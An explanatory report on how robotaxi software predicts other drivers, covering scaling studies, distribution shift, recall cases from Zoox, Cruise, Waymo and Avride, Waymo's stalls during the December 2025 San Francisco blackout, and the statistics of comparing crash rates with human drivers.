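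In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested one way to get a wider range of moves. They trained models only on the movements of road users around Waymo's cars, then had the models predict what the Waymo cars did. Ten miles of observing others helped about as much as two or three miles of demonstrations by Waymo's own test drivers. The observations add useful variety because other drivers cut in and bluff in ways that a professional test driver rarely does. But those drivers also tend to edge forward when they expect it to work, so the 95% error would remain. To remove it, a company would have to vary the car's moves for reasons unrelated to the other driver, perhaps by randomizing, within safe limits, when the car starts to creep.

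### Cues that only accompany the right action

Suppose a driver waits at a crossroads for 10 seconds while a recorder saves 10 frames a second. In about 99 of the 100 frames, the correct action is to stay still. A network can get all of these right by learning that a stationary car should remain stationary, without learning anything about the other cars. It then fails in the one frame where the driver goes, so on the road, a car with this policy might never leave the crossroads.

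Xu and colleagues cite research that found a similar shortcut in nuScenes, a widely used public dataset, where simply extending a car's past motion gave strong results without any camera images. Their own baseline model might also rely on this shortcut. It receives three seconds of its own car's motion but only one set of current camera images, so it has a record of how its own car has been slowing but not of how the other car has. The raters also choose a moment when the recorded car has already begun to react, so its past speed may reveal part of the answer.

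Malinin and colleagues recommend ensembles, groups of networks trained separately on the same task. Each network may pick up different misleading cues, and combining their forecasts partly cancels these out. Combining forecasts can't remove a cue that every network learns, which is likely to happen if the cue appears throughout the training data. Engineers can look for such cues by changing one detail of a scene, such as the car's past speed, and checking whether the plan changes when it shouldn't.

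### From Moscow to other cities and weather

Malinin and colleagues' Shifts benchmark measures how motion predictors perform in conditions that differ from their training data, a change researchers call distribution shift. The Russian company Yandex recorded 600,000 ten-second scenes in six places. The predictors trained only on Moscow scenes without precipitation, using five seconds of movement to forecast the next five. The final test compared new Moscow scenes of the same kind with scenes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, Michigan, some with precipitation.

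The table gives the results for an ensemble of five networks that imitate recorded driving. Each forecast contains up to five candidate paths.

| Error | Moscow, no precipitation | New cities and weather | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, best path | 0.78 m | 1.01 m | 31% |
| Final position, best path | 1.64 m | 2.28 m | 39% |
| Final position, weighted by confidence | 2.24 m | 2.96 m | 32% |

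The increase in error varied by location. In a separate development set from Skolkovo, Innopolis and Modiin, the final error of the best path rose by only 22%. City and weather changed together, so these figures don't show how much each contributed. Traffic in Tel Aviv may also be harder to predict even for a model trained there, which could explain some of the increase. A fairer measure of the shift would compare the Moscow model with a local one on the same streets.

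The ensemble was about 6% more accurate than a single network in both settings, so the relative loss from moving from one to the other was unchanged. If the loss had come mainly from the networks' misleading cues, and combining the networks had cancelled those cues, the gap should have narrowed.

A predictor that becomes less accurate in a new place is less dangerous if it also reports high uncertainty there. Malinin and colleagues gave each forecast an uncertainty score and tested the scores by imagining a person who corrects the most uncertain forecasts first. If four forecasts have errors of 4, 1, 1 and 0 metres, the average error is 1.5 metres. Correcting one forecast lowers the average to 0.5 if the most uncertain forecast is the one that is 4 metres out, but leaves it at 1.5 if the most uncertain is the perfect one. Plotting the average error against the number of corrections gives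 a curve, and a smaller area under it is better. The ensemble's uncertainty score was quite good at picking out bad forecasts, with an area of 0.26 compared with about 0.54 for correcting forecasts in random order.

The ensemble's uncertainty score was almost useless for recognising unfamiliar conditions. Given one scene from Moscow and one from the new conditions, the ensemble assigned the higher uncertainty to the new one only about 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Malinin and colleagues suggest that data uncertainty may be high everywhere. For example, a driver who hasn't signalled at a T-junction is hard to predict in Moscow too. A robotaxi could use such a score to decide when to slow down or ask for remote help with a particular forecast, but not to detect that it has left its operational design domain.

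*Forecasting the Past* (2026) detects unfamiliar scenes using gradients, which indicate how a training step would change the network. It uses the Shifts data to test the method on changes in weather and place, and Argoverse 1 to test it on changes in how people drive. The unusual driving in the Argoverse test is artificial, so success there would be weaker evidence that the method can detect unexpected behaviour by real drivers.

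### Recordings made in snow

Two Canadian datasets contain a lot of winter driving. Researchers recorded the Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions dataset (CADC) around Waterloo, Ontario, and labelled vehicles and pedestrians with three-dimensional boxes. A University of Toronto team recorded Boreas by driving the same route in all seasons, mainly to test how well a car can locate itself and detect objects. Both contain ordinary traffic, so drivers must sometimes have given way to one another. But the labels only show where things are, so they don't record who yielded or whether a car that kept moving was unable to stop. CADC and Boreas are therefore more useful for perception than for learning how people negotiate on ice.

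Shifts comes closer to what a predictor needs because it contains vehicle tracks recorded in falling snow. However, its weather labels record precipitation, not what is on the road, so a Moscow street covered in last week's snow could be labelled as having no precipitation and included in the training data.

Waymo fills some of the gap with simulation, and recreated a snowy Bourbon Street after a rare snowfall in New Orleans. Chen told Hawkins that the company's models also distinguish wet, powdery and slushy snow and feed this information back into training. Chen told the Star Tribune that "the same Waymo Driver navigating foggy San Francisco will navigate snowy Minneapolis". The Shifts results are a reason to want measurements before accepting that claim, because the predictors it tested lost accuracy when both the city and the weather changed. Simulated snow can provide plenty of practice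 with skidding and hidden lane markings, but the simulated people still respond according to a model that developers must base on real drivers.

### Whether more data is enough

The best evidence that more data and computing help comes from Baniodeh and colleagues, who were all at Waymo. Their dataset contained 447,000 hours of driving by people, and they trained 84 networks of different sizes on it. The error in predicting movement fell smoothly as they used more computing, following:

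error = aC^b + L

*C* is the amount of computing, *b* is negative, and *L* is the level below which the error doesn't fall. With ten times the computing, the best network had about 4.3 times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and used about 2.8 times as many examples. These networks were about one-fiftieth the size of the best language model trained with the same amount of computing, and they needed far more examples for their size. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is partly because most driving data shows uneventful driving, such as going straight.

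If the floor comes from the unpredictability of traffic itself, more hours of the same recordings won't lower it. Baniodeh and colleagues think the likelier causes are the limited dataset, overlapping examples and the basic description of the scene that the networks received, in which case better data could still reduce the error. They also cite a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues in which giving rare scenes a larger share of the data brought significant gains, so the choice of data matters as well as the amount.

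Larger networks also drove better in closed-loop simulation, where a car's actions change what happens next. The test scenes were varied and chosen to be interesting, so the improvement wasn't limited to driving straight. But a run failed if the car caused a collision or progressed much more or much less than the human driver had, so a car that safely went first where the human had waited could fail. The other road users were a mix of recordings and models trained to imitate people, so the simulation had the recordings' gaps too. Baniodeh and colleagues caution that their tests cover too narrow a range of computing to establish a law for driving performance.

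In an essay on edge cases years earlier, Brooks argued the opposing case that every neighbourhood has its own awkward situations, and that handling them takes an understanding of people. For example, a gentle toot of the horn is reasonable behind a driver who is texting, but rude behind someone helping a frail person out of a car. Once, roadworks closed the only legal way out of his street, and he had to drive the wrong way down a one-way street. He thought cars would eventually handle all this, but that partial adoption would take at least a decade, and that they might not reach his own part of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for thirty years.

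A reader named Brad replied that fleets would soon meet every situation a person could think of. He said engineers would test thousands of variations of each one in a simulator, and staff in a control centre would handle the rest. Brooks agreed with the methods and disagreed only about how long they would take.

Both have been partly right. Brooks was right to doubt the common forecast that companies would fill the streets with driverless cars by 2020. Brad described fairly accurately how Waymo now works, with large fleets, simulation and remote staff. He put Waymo's experience at 4 million kilometres, and by October 2025 its cars had covered about 40 times that distance in driverless operation alone. But he expected the cars to reach Cambridge "before long", and in October 2025 neighbouring Boston was still among the cities Waymo hoped to enter. Whether taxi fleets in parts of some cities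 count as partial adoption is debatable.

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that his technology forecasts have held up well and were, if anything, a little too optimistic. He now thinks that Waymo has a chance of succeeding. For the decade to 2036, he predicts that only Waymo and Zoox will matter in the United States, and that the rate of human intervention will decide whether the business is profitable. The first prediction already looks less certain, because Tesla was carrying passengers in Texas and Florida by December 2026. To support the second, he points to a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo's cars sent more requests for help than its staff could promptly answer. This is a good argument about cost but weaker evidence that the technology has failed, because Brooks had expected remote help to be part of the solution.

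The scaling results imply that failures should keep falling as Waymo adds data and computing. The company's expansion since 2025 is consistent with this, but Waymo has also changed its sensors and gained operating experience, so the expansion doesn't isolate the effect of scale. A better test would be to compare how often cars need human help per thousand miles in the first months after each launch. If what Waymo learns in one city helps in the next, each launch should start at a lower rate than the last. If Brooks is right that every neighbourhood brings its own problems, the rate should jump with each launch, probably most in snowy cities such as Denver.

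## Wrong predictions and stalled cars on public roads

The rate at which robotaxis need human help would be a good measure of progress, but outsiders can't easily get it. Waymo reports long stoppages to the California Public Utilities Commission every quarter but claims the figures are confidential. Most public knowledge of failures therefore comes from individual cases that companies describe in recall filings or in answers to regulators.

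When a company recalls the software in driverless cars it owns, it rarely needs to bring them to a garage, and it often updates them before reporting the fault to NHTSA. In several of these reports, companies attributed the fault to a wrong prediction of what another vehicle would do. Cars failed differently during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, when they stopped in the road because their software could not determine whether to proceed.

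### The Zoox crash in Las Vegas

On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi hit a passenger car in Las Vegas. This crash led to the recall over cars that creep out of driveways. The published accounts give no clock times or distances and neither car's exact speed, but they do give the order of events:

1. The passenger car moved towards the robotaxi's lane from the side.
2. The robotaxi's software predicted, with too much confidence, that the car would continue into the lane.
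3. The robotaxi slowed down and steered to the right.
4. The other driver stopped in the shoulder lane.
5. The robotaxi braked hard but still hit the car.

The second step comes from Zoox's filing with NHTSA, and the rest from a company statement that David Shepardson reported for Reuters. Steering right makes sense if the car was about to cross from the right, because the robotaxi could then pass behind it. Once the driver stopped, the robotaxi was heading for the stopped car. Zoox says the car stayed in the shoulder lane, so the robotaxi would probably have missed it by staying in its own lane.

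At the fault's threshold of 40 miles an hour, a car covers about 18 metres a second, and hard braking at 6 metres per second squared stops it in 3 seconds and 27 metres. A robotaxi still travelling at that speed had to detect the other driver's stop at least 27 metres, or 1.5 seconds, before reaching the car. At 30 miles an hour, it could stop in 15 metres. The shorter stopping distance may be why the fault didn't cause collisions at lower speeds, though the filing doesn't explain the threshold.

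Overconfidence can change which action a planner chooses. Suppose that a crash has a penalty of 1,000, and that braking hard in the lane has a penalty of 10 because someone might run into the robotaxi from behind. Steering right has no penalty if the other car goes, but causes a crash if it stops. With a 10% chance that the driver will stop, steering has an expected penalty of 100, so the planner should brake. If the software puts that chance at 0.5%, the expected penalty falls to 5 and the planner steers. (This assumes that the robotaxi has enough room to stop.)

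Zoox's descriptions of the other driver also differ. In the filing, Zoox describes a vehicle that "incrementally encroaches", but in a public statement quoted in Fox Business' *Amazon's Zoox recalls robotaxi for software update after Las Vegas crash*, it describes the car as "quickly approaching" the lane. Both could be true if the driver approached fast and then crept. But a fast approach is better evidence that a driver means to go, so the wording affects how unreasonable the prediction seems.

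Zoox paused all driverless operations after the crash. Two days later, it resumed them in areas with maximum speeds below 40 miles an hour, after confirming the threshold in simulation. By 17 April, it had installed new software on every affected vehicle. The recall covered all 270 vehicles that had run the affected software since August 2024, including test vehicles with human drivers. The filing reports only one crash. Its entry for the cause largely repeats the description of the defect, so it doesn't explain why the software's confidence was so high.

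### A speeding car in a right-turn lane

The *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) from Cruise, which was General Motors' robotaxi company, describes a crash that followed a wrong prediction. On 3 June 2022, a driverless Cruise car was making an unprotected left turn when an oncoming car approached at about 40 miles an hour in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25. The software predicted that the oncoming car would turn right, into the street the Cruise car was entering, so the Cruise car braked hard partway through its turn to avoid a frontal collision. But the other driver left the turn lane, went straight and hit the Cruise car's right rear side.

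A car's presence in a right-turn lane is normally strong evidence that it will turn right, but it has to slow down first. Even using all the grip of a dry road, a car can take a right turn with a radius of 8 metres at only about 17 miles an hour, and slowing to that speed from 40 takes about 19 metres. Suppose that 98% of drivers in the lane turn right, and that 1% of those who turn are still doing 40 at some point near the corner, compared with half of those who go straight. The chance that a driver doing 40 at that point will turn right is then about 50%, down from 98%.

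The filing doesn't give the car's distance, so it's unclear how much the car's speed should have changed the prediction. But the driver was already speeding, which made it less safe to assume they would obey the lane markings.

Stopping kept the Cruise car out of the oncoming car's way if that car turned right, but left the back of the Cruise car in its path if it went straight. In that case, finishing the turn quickly might have been safer.

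Cruise argued that its car had to choose between two risks and took the one with less potential for a serious collision. The police found the other driver most at fault, for speeding in the turn lane. Cruise's argument is a reasonable defence against blame, and a frontal collision may well have been worse. But Cruise also determined that its updated software would have chosen a different path and avoided the crash, so the car had a safer option. Cruise says it filed the report in deference to NHTSA's position and for transparency.

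After the crash, Cruise stopped its cars from making unprotected left turns and reduced its service area. It updated the software on 6 July and then gradually reintroduced the turns.

### A hidden bus and a truck towed backwards

Another driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus, which has two sections joined by a flexible coupling, in San Francisco on 23 March 2023. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car detected both sections as the bus pulled out from a stop, but the rear section then hid the front one. When the bus slowed, the software treated the hidden front section as still moving forward and predicted that the rear would follow it. The car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 miles an hour, according to The Robot Report.

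The software gave more weight to the assumed movement of the hidden section than to the slowing of the section directly in front of the car, although keeping track of vehicles that the sensors can't see is normally useful. Cruise had introduced the fault in a software release that January, and 300 vehicles had the affected versions.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes another case involving two joined vehicles. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was driving straight along a shared turn lane, pulling a pickup that faced backwards and stuck out at an angle into the next lane. A Waymo car came up behind in that lane and hit the pickup.

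Vehicles usually move in the direction they point, so a predictor can learn to rely on their orientation. The pickup kept moving along the street while pointing at an angle to it. Waymo (2024) attributed its wrong prediction to this "persistent orientation mismatch".

The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither collision injured anyone. Both robotaxis ran software with the same fault, whereas one human driver's mistake doesn't make the next driver likely to repeat it. Waymo updated all 444 affected vehicles by 12 January 2024.

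### Related recalls in 2026

Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) describes a fault similar to overconfident prediction. Avride, which tests automated cars with a human operator on board, recalled software on 223 vehicles because they could move into the next lane without properly yielding to a vehicle there. It attributes this to "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence". That phrase describes the car's own movement, so the error could have been in perception, prediction or planning. The remedy stops the planner from changing lanes when the software identifies a possible conflict.

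NHTSA had opened an investigation in May, citing 21 incidents between December 2025 and April 2026. Between January and March, Avride released the updates that it says fixed the fault, and it finished installing them on 27 April. Some of the incidents may therefore have involved cars that already had one or more of the updates, but the filing doesn't list which updates each car had.

A Waymo recall in November concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that it followed a collision in which something temporarily hid an officer from the car. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), on a car-enthusiast site, adds details from the filing. On 8 May, the robotaxi stopped at an officer's signal. Passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer, the intersection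 looked clear, and the car moved forward into another vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

The Cruise car relied too heavily on stored information about the hidden front of the bus, while the Waymo car apparently gave too little weight to an earlier instruction. A single rule about how long to keep information can't fix both faults, because a bus can slow down while it is out of sight, but an order to stop should normally hold until someone cancels it.

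Other recalls that year, such as Waymo's flood recall in May, concerned road hazards more than other drivers' intentions. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers another recall, of cars that might enter freeway construction zones at speed.

### Why recalls don't give a failure rate

The number of vehicles in a recall shows how widely a company had installed the software, so a larger recall can just mean a larger fleet. Zoox's recall of 270 vehicles and Waymo's recall of 444 were each associated with one or two collisions.

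Cruise comes closer to giving a rate, reporting one such event in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns. But an estimate based on one event is very imprecise. If every turn carried the same risk, the 95% confidence interval would run from about one in 22,000 turns to one in almost 5 million. The total also includes turns with no speeding car nearby. If only 500 of the turns involved an oncoming car traveling at 40 miles an hour in a turn lane, the rate in that situation would be one in 500.

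Zoox's filing doesn't give a comparable total, such as the number of cars that had crept out of driveways in front of its robotaxis when the robotaxis were traveling at over 40 miles an hour. Recall filings also leave out wrong predictions that ended harmlessly because the other driver braked or the paths didn't cross. The companies write the accounts, in several of these cases after discussions with a regulator. The filings are therefore good evidence that a type of error occurs and of how it can lead to a crash, but they can't be used to rank companies or estimate an overall crash rate.

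### When stopping is the problem

A planner can stop the car when its prediction is uncertain, but stopping can also be dangerous. Shepardson reports that NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 after Zoox vehicles braked unexpectedly and two motorcyclists were injured in rear-end collisions. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* concerns a similar risk from unexpected braking. A car that stays stopped also blocks the road. The freezing-robot argument concerned a single machine in a crowd, but many Waymo cars stopped in San Francisco on the evening of 20 December 2025.

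A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city. The main outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked about two hours later, affecting about 130,000 customers, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). Traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers have to work out the order among themselves.

Waymo (2026) says in a filing with the Public Utilities Commission that its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. A car at a dark signal sometimes sends a request for a person to confirm that it should proceed, and it waits for the answer. At about 5 pm, the number of these requests rose far above normal and the answers slowed down, so cars stood at junctions while they waited. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day.

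Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the outage, says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. According to the later filing, 829 vehicles entered the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and there were 1,593 stops of two minutes or more among them. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself.

Dividing 1,593 by 7,000 wouldn't give a failure rate. As Waymo points out, some of the stops happened in traffic jams or at congested merges, and a car that waited ten minutes before crossing a dark junction could appear in both totals. A two-minute stop is also counted the same as an hour-long one.

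San Francisco's county transportation authority, SFCTA, says that stopped Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. It counts at least 63 cases in which people had to retrieve a car manually. Its summary also gives a figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this appears to be the number of stops, since only 829 vehicles were in the area.

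### How remote assistance works

Remote assistance lets a person at a distance answer a car's question or suggest an action without steering it. At a dark signal, the exchange has four steps:

1. The car stops and sends a request for confirmation.
2. The request waits until a member of staff is free.
3. That person assesses the situation and sends an answer.
4. The car's own software takes the answer into account and does the driving.

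Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) describes the same division of work, in which staff advise the car on the safest action but don't take control. A delayed or broken video link can therefore do less harm, because nobody is steering through it. But the car still depends on the link if it has to wait for an answer before moving.

Waymo has about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. A small staff can serve a large fleet on a normal day because the cars need help at different times. If 400 cars each needed one minute of help every four hours, fewer than two assistants would be busy on average. More than six requests would overlap only about 0.2% of the time, so twenty assistants would seem more than enough.

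Suppose that during a blackout each car sends the staff a question after every 20 minutes of driving. If an answer still takes one minute, 19 of the 20 staff are busy on average. If it takes two minutes, perhaps because the streets are more chaotic, the company would need 36 staff. Twenty people can give only 10 answers a minute, so each of the 400 cars gets one every 40 minutes. Each car drives for 20 of those minutes and is stopped for the other 20, so half the fleet is stopped at any moment.

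These numbers are invented, but they show how a system can cope for hours and then fail quickly when demand or response time rises slightly. The 5 pm surge also came around sunset, when an unlit signal may have been harder to recognise.

Requests from a fleet arrive together because the cars meet the same event at the same time and run the same software. If one car is too uncertain to cross a dark junction, others will probably be too uncertain to cross similar ones. Human drivers vary more, and the bolder ones keep some traffic moving. Once a few cars have stopped, the queues behind them may cause other robotaxis to send requests too.

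Bryant Walker Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking one another. Answering their requests in order may therefore work poorly, because a blocked car can't use its answer until the car in its way moves. A better system would first answer the car whose departure would free the most others.

A disaster can also cut the connection that cars use to ask for help. Experts who spoke to Axios at first suspected a lost connection. Waymo later blamed the number of requests instead, but an earthquake could plausibly cause both problems.

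### What Waymo changed, and what its critics want

Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout and alert its cars to it. A Bayesian calculation shows why this would reduce requests. If one signal in 1,000 is dark on a normal day, and the cameras miss a working light one time in 1,000, a car that detects no light has only about a 50% chance of being at a dark signal, so sending a request is sensible. In a marked area where 95% of signals are dark, the chance is over 99.99%.

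Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, said that cars in such an outage no longer need to contact remote assistance at dark lights, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). Waymo also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark lights, so it can react sooner. Neither change helps the car predict what other drivers will do, such as whether the driver on its right will wait.

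Software was at least part of the cause of Waymo's problems during the blackout, because the cars' caution produced the requests and Waymo has since changed how the cars treat dark signals. More staff or an earlier pause would also have helped. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem seemed to be an "operational management failure" and not a software fault. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, told Axios that the event was "not an edge case" because California often loses power. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that she sees a need to regulate how operators use remote assistance.

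Smith's objection is about what counts as a safe stop. The industry's scale of automation expects a level 4 system to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, while a level 3 system can depend on a person to take over. Smith says a car arguably belongs in level 3 if it stops in a live traffic lane to wait for help when a human driver wouldn't stop there. This would set a minimum standard for where a car may stop, but a car already boxed in at a junction might be unable to meet it.

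City officials complained most about communication. They called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood contrasted that wait with the 30 seconds he said the law requires. At the March 2026 hearing, Sam Cooper of Waymo conceded that the company "did not perform well in that regard", according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

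In January, Waymo refused to tell the state regulator how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released the count of stops three weeks later. At the March hearing, it declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or to give its ratio of remote staff to vehicles. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether it could handle another surge. Law professor Matthew Wansley and Smith have proposed that regulators require companies to take part in simulated emergencies, which would test this directly.

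### Moving to avoid being in the way

A company can reduce stalls by making its cars readier to move, but the cars may then go when they should wait. Ten days before the blackout, Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles that sometimes passed stopped school buses. In the United States, drivers must generally wait while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing.

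According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its driving software includes features that keep the car from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After the change, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drove the car on to clear the way. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations but no collisions.

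The feature had existed before August without causing this behaviour. A new prediction method exposed a problem in how the planner ranked priorities, so testing the predictor alone might not have revealed it. On 17 November 2025, Waymo finished installing a fix that stops the car from prioritising clearing the way over waiting for the bus.

A year later, NHTSA began examining whether that update had worked. Reuters reported in The Straits Times that most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had installed the update.

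## How to test a driving policy on rare and ambiguous cases

NHTSA could check Waymo's school-bus fix because robotaxis meet school buses on most weekdays. It is much harder to check how a driverless car handles a human driver sliding towards an unmarked crossroads, because a whole fleet may meet that situation only a few times a winter. Crash statistics are now strong evidence about ordinary driving in warm cities, but for rarer encounters, companies use recordings, simulation and test tracks, which all depend on assumptions about how people behave.

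### Crash rates compared with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with a benchmark for human drivers. It builds the benchmark from police records and mileage estimates for the same areas, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Waymo's cars had 0.01 crashes with a serious or fatal injury per million miles, compared with 0.21 for the benchmark, or about 3 crashes where average drivers would have had 58. The comparison includes crashes that were the other driver's fault.

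For crashes with any reported injury, the main types were:

| Crash type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Sideswipes and similar | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |

If the benchmark is exact, 15 intersection crashes give a 95% confidence interval of about 94% to 98% for the reduction. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) had reported the same 96% reduction after 56.7 million miles, with an interval of 87% to 99%. For intersection crashes in which an airbag deployed, the reduction was 91%, with an interval of 76% to 98%.

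These intervals don't cover errors in the benchmark. A national estimate suggests that people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to account for this. Its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes of all types than the adjusted benchmark. Without the adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in four cities between 2021 and 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), released on 23 July, reports that the Waymo cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile. The researchers examined 736 crashes on public roads involving several companies' automated vehicles, and judged that a reasonable person would have reported about 22% of them to the police. Of these, 64 involved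 Waymo cars without a human driver, over about 50 million miles.

TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. If the human rate is exact, the 95% interval for the reduction, based on 64 Waymo crashes, is about 60% to 76%. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) had to use Waymo's own mileage figures, and it couldn't calculate a rate for any other company because no others publish their driverless mileage.

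The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco. Austin's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small. In Waymo's figures for injury crashes, San Francisco instead had the largest reduction of the five cities, at 90%. Both analyses could be right, because they cover different years and kinds of crash. A car in dense traffic might avoid most injuries and still have many minor collisions.

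The IIHS study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), also reports that Waymo's driverless cars were rear-ended 40% less often per mile than human drivers were, and rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often. If hesitation does cause Waymo's cars to be hit from behind, it didn't raise the overall rate of those crashes above the human rate, though it may have made the reduction smaller.

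Insurance claims have also been used to check whether Waymo looks safer only because its new cars are compared with older ones. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles. Property-damage claims were 88% lower than for drivers overall, and bodily-injury claims were 92% lower. Compared with drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance, they were 86% and 90% lower.

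Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compares the types of crashes that driverless and human-driven vehicles have, which doesn't require mileage data. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars, between 0.23 and 0.46 times the human share. Jang used a language model to classify the companies' crash descriptions, which could have introduced errors, so he also counted every crash in which either vehicle was turning left or making a U-turn. With that count, the ratio was 0.57 to 0.76 in most versions of the comparison, but above 1 after he reweighted the human crashes to resemble the conditions in which driverless cars operate. The finding is therefore less certain than the first set of ratios suggests.

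Another of Jang's results is more useful for studying negotiation. In crashes between vehicles going straight across each other's paths, the automated vehicle was stopped at impact in 20% of cases, compared with 0.4% for human-driven vehicles. Some of these cars may have been hit after stopping to yield, and others may have stopped in the way. Reading the cases one by one would be a good way to look for the hesitation that Brown filmed at four-way stops.

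### What a good average can hide

According to Waymo, the cities in its data have no appreciable snowfall, so neither its figures nor the human benchmark covers driving in snow. Its public service in Denver opened two months after the data end. The comparison with human drivers also leaves out freeways, doesn't adjust for the time of day, and combines results from every software version the company has used without a driver.

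A policy could have an excellent average and still be dangerous in snow. Suppose that it has 0.01 serious crashes per million miles on clear roads and 1 per million in snow, and that snow accounts for 1% of its miles. The overall rate is:

0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.02

This is about 90% below Waymo's human benchmark of 0.21, but the rate in snow is almost five times the benchmark.

Results can vary with conditions, so an average needs to be broken down by condition. A 2024 study by Abdel-Aty and Ding, which Jang summarises, matched 2,100 accidents involving automated or driver-assistance systems with more than 35,000 involving human drivers. Accidents were less likely with the systems in most matched scenarios, but 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as likely when turning. These ratios can't be applied to Waymo because the study combined robotaxis with cars that a person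 was supervising.

The 96% reduction in injury crashes at intersections is also an average. Waymo's 15 crashes and the 404 in its benchmark come from junctions with signals, with stop signs and with no control, so the reduction at unmarked crossroads could be much smaller. Measuring it would require counting both the crashes at those crossroads and how often the cars met another driver there.

### How many miles without a crash would be enough

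Suppose that a car has no serious crashes in snow for a long time. To work out what this proves, start with a policy whose true rate is *r* crashes per mile. If crashes happen independently and the rate is constant, the probability of driving *n* miles without one is:

P(no crashes) = e^(−rn)

A policy with a high rate is unlikely to have a long clean record. To rule out a rate of *r* or more with 95% confidence, the company has to drive until such a record would have no more than a 5% chance of occurring:

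e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05) / r

Since −ln(0.05) is about 3, the required distance is three divided by the rate. For 0.2 serious crashes per million miles, roughly the human benchmark, this is about 15 million miles. If snow makes up 1% of the fleet's driving, the fleet has to drive about 1.5 billion miles to collect 15 million in snow. A single crash in snow would raise the required distance in snow to about 24 million miles.

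Waymo's cars drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, driving 1.5 billion miles would take about seven and a half years. The company could shorten that time by expanding faster or by sending cars to snowy places, as it already does for testing.

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. They calculate the number of failure-free miles required as n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), where *C* is the confidence level and *R* is the chance of completing a mile without a failure. This formula gives practically the same result when failures are rare. Cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate a fatality rate no higher than the American average of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Estimating a rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

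Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing a 20% reduction in reported injuries would take 161 million miles, or 7.3 years for 100 cars driving day and night. Waymo has now driven more than that, and its reduction is much larger than 20%, which makes it easier to detect. But Waymo drove those miles after it had put driverless cars on the road. Kalra and Paddock's main argument, that nobody could collect enough miles before launch, still applies to fatalities and to each new rare condition.

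The figure of 15 million miles is optimistic because it depends on several assumptions. The software has to stay the same throughout, or each update has to be at least as safe as the version before. A company can't assume this, since Waymo's August 2025 change to its prediction software led some cars to pass stopped school buses. The snowy miles also have to resemble the ones the car will drive later, so miles in light flurries on a ploughed road can't show how safely it will drive on an icy hill. Crashes have to be independent too, and they may not be, because every car in a fleet can have the same fault.

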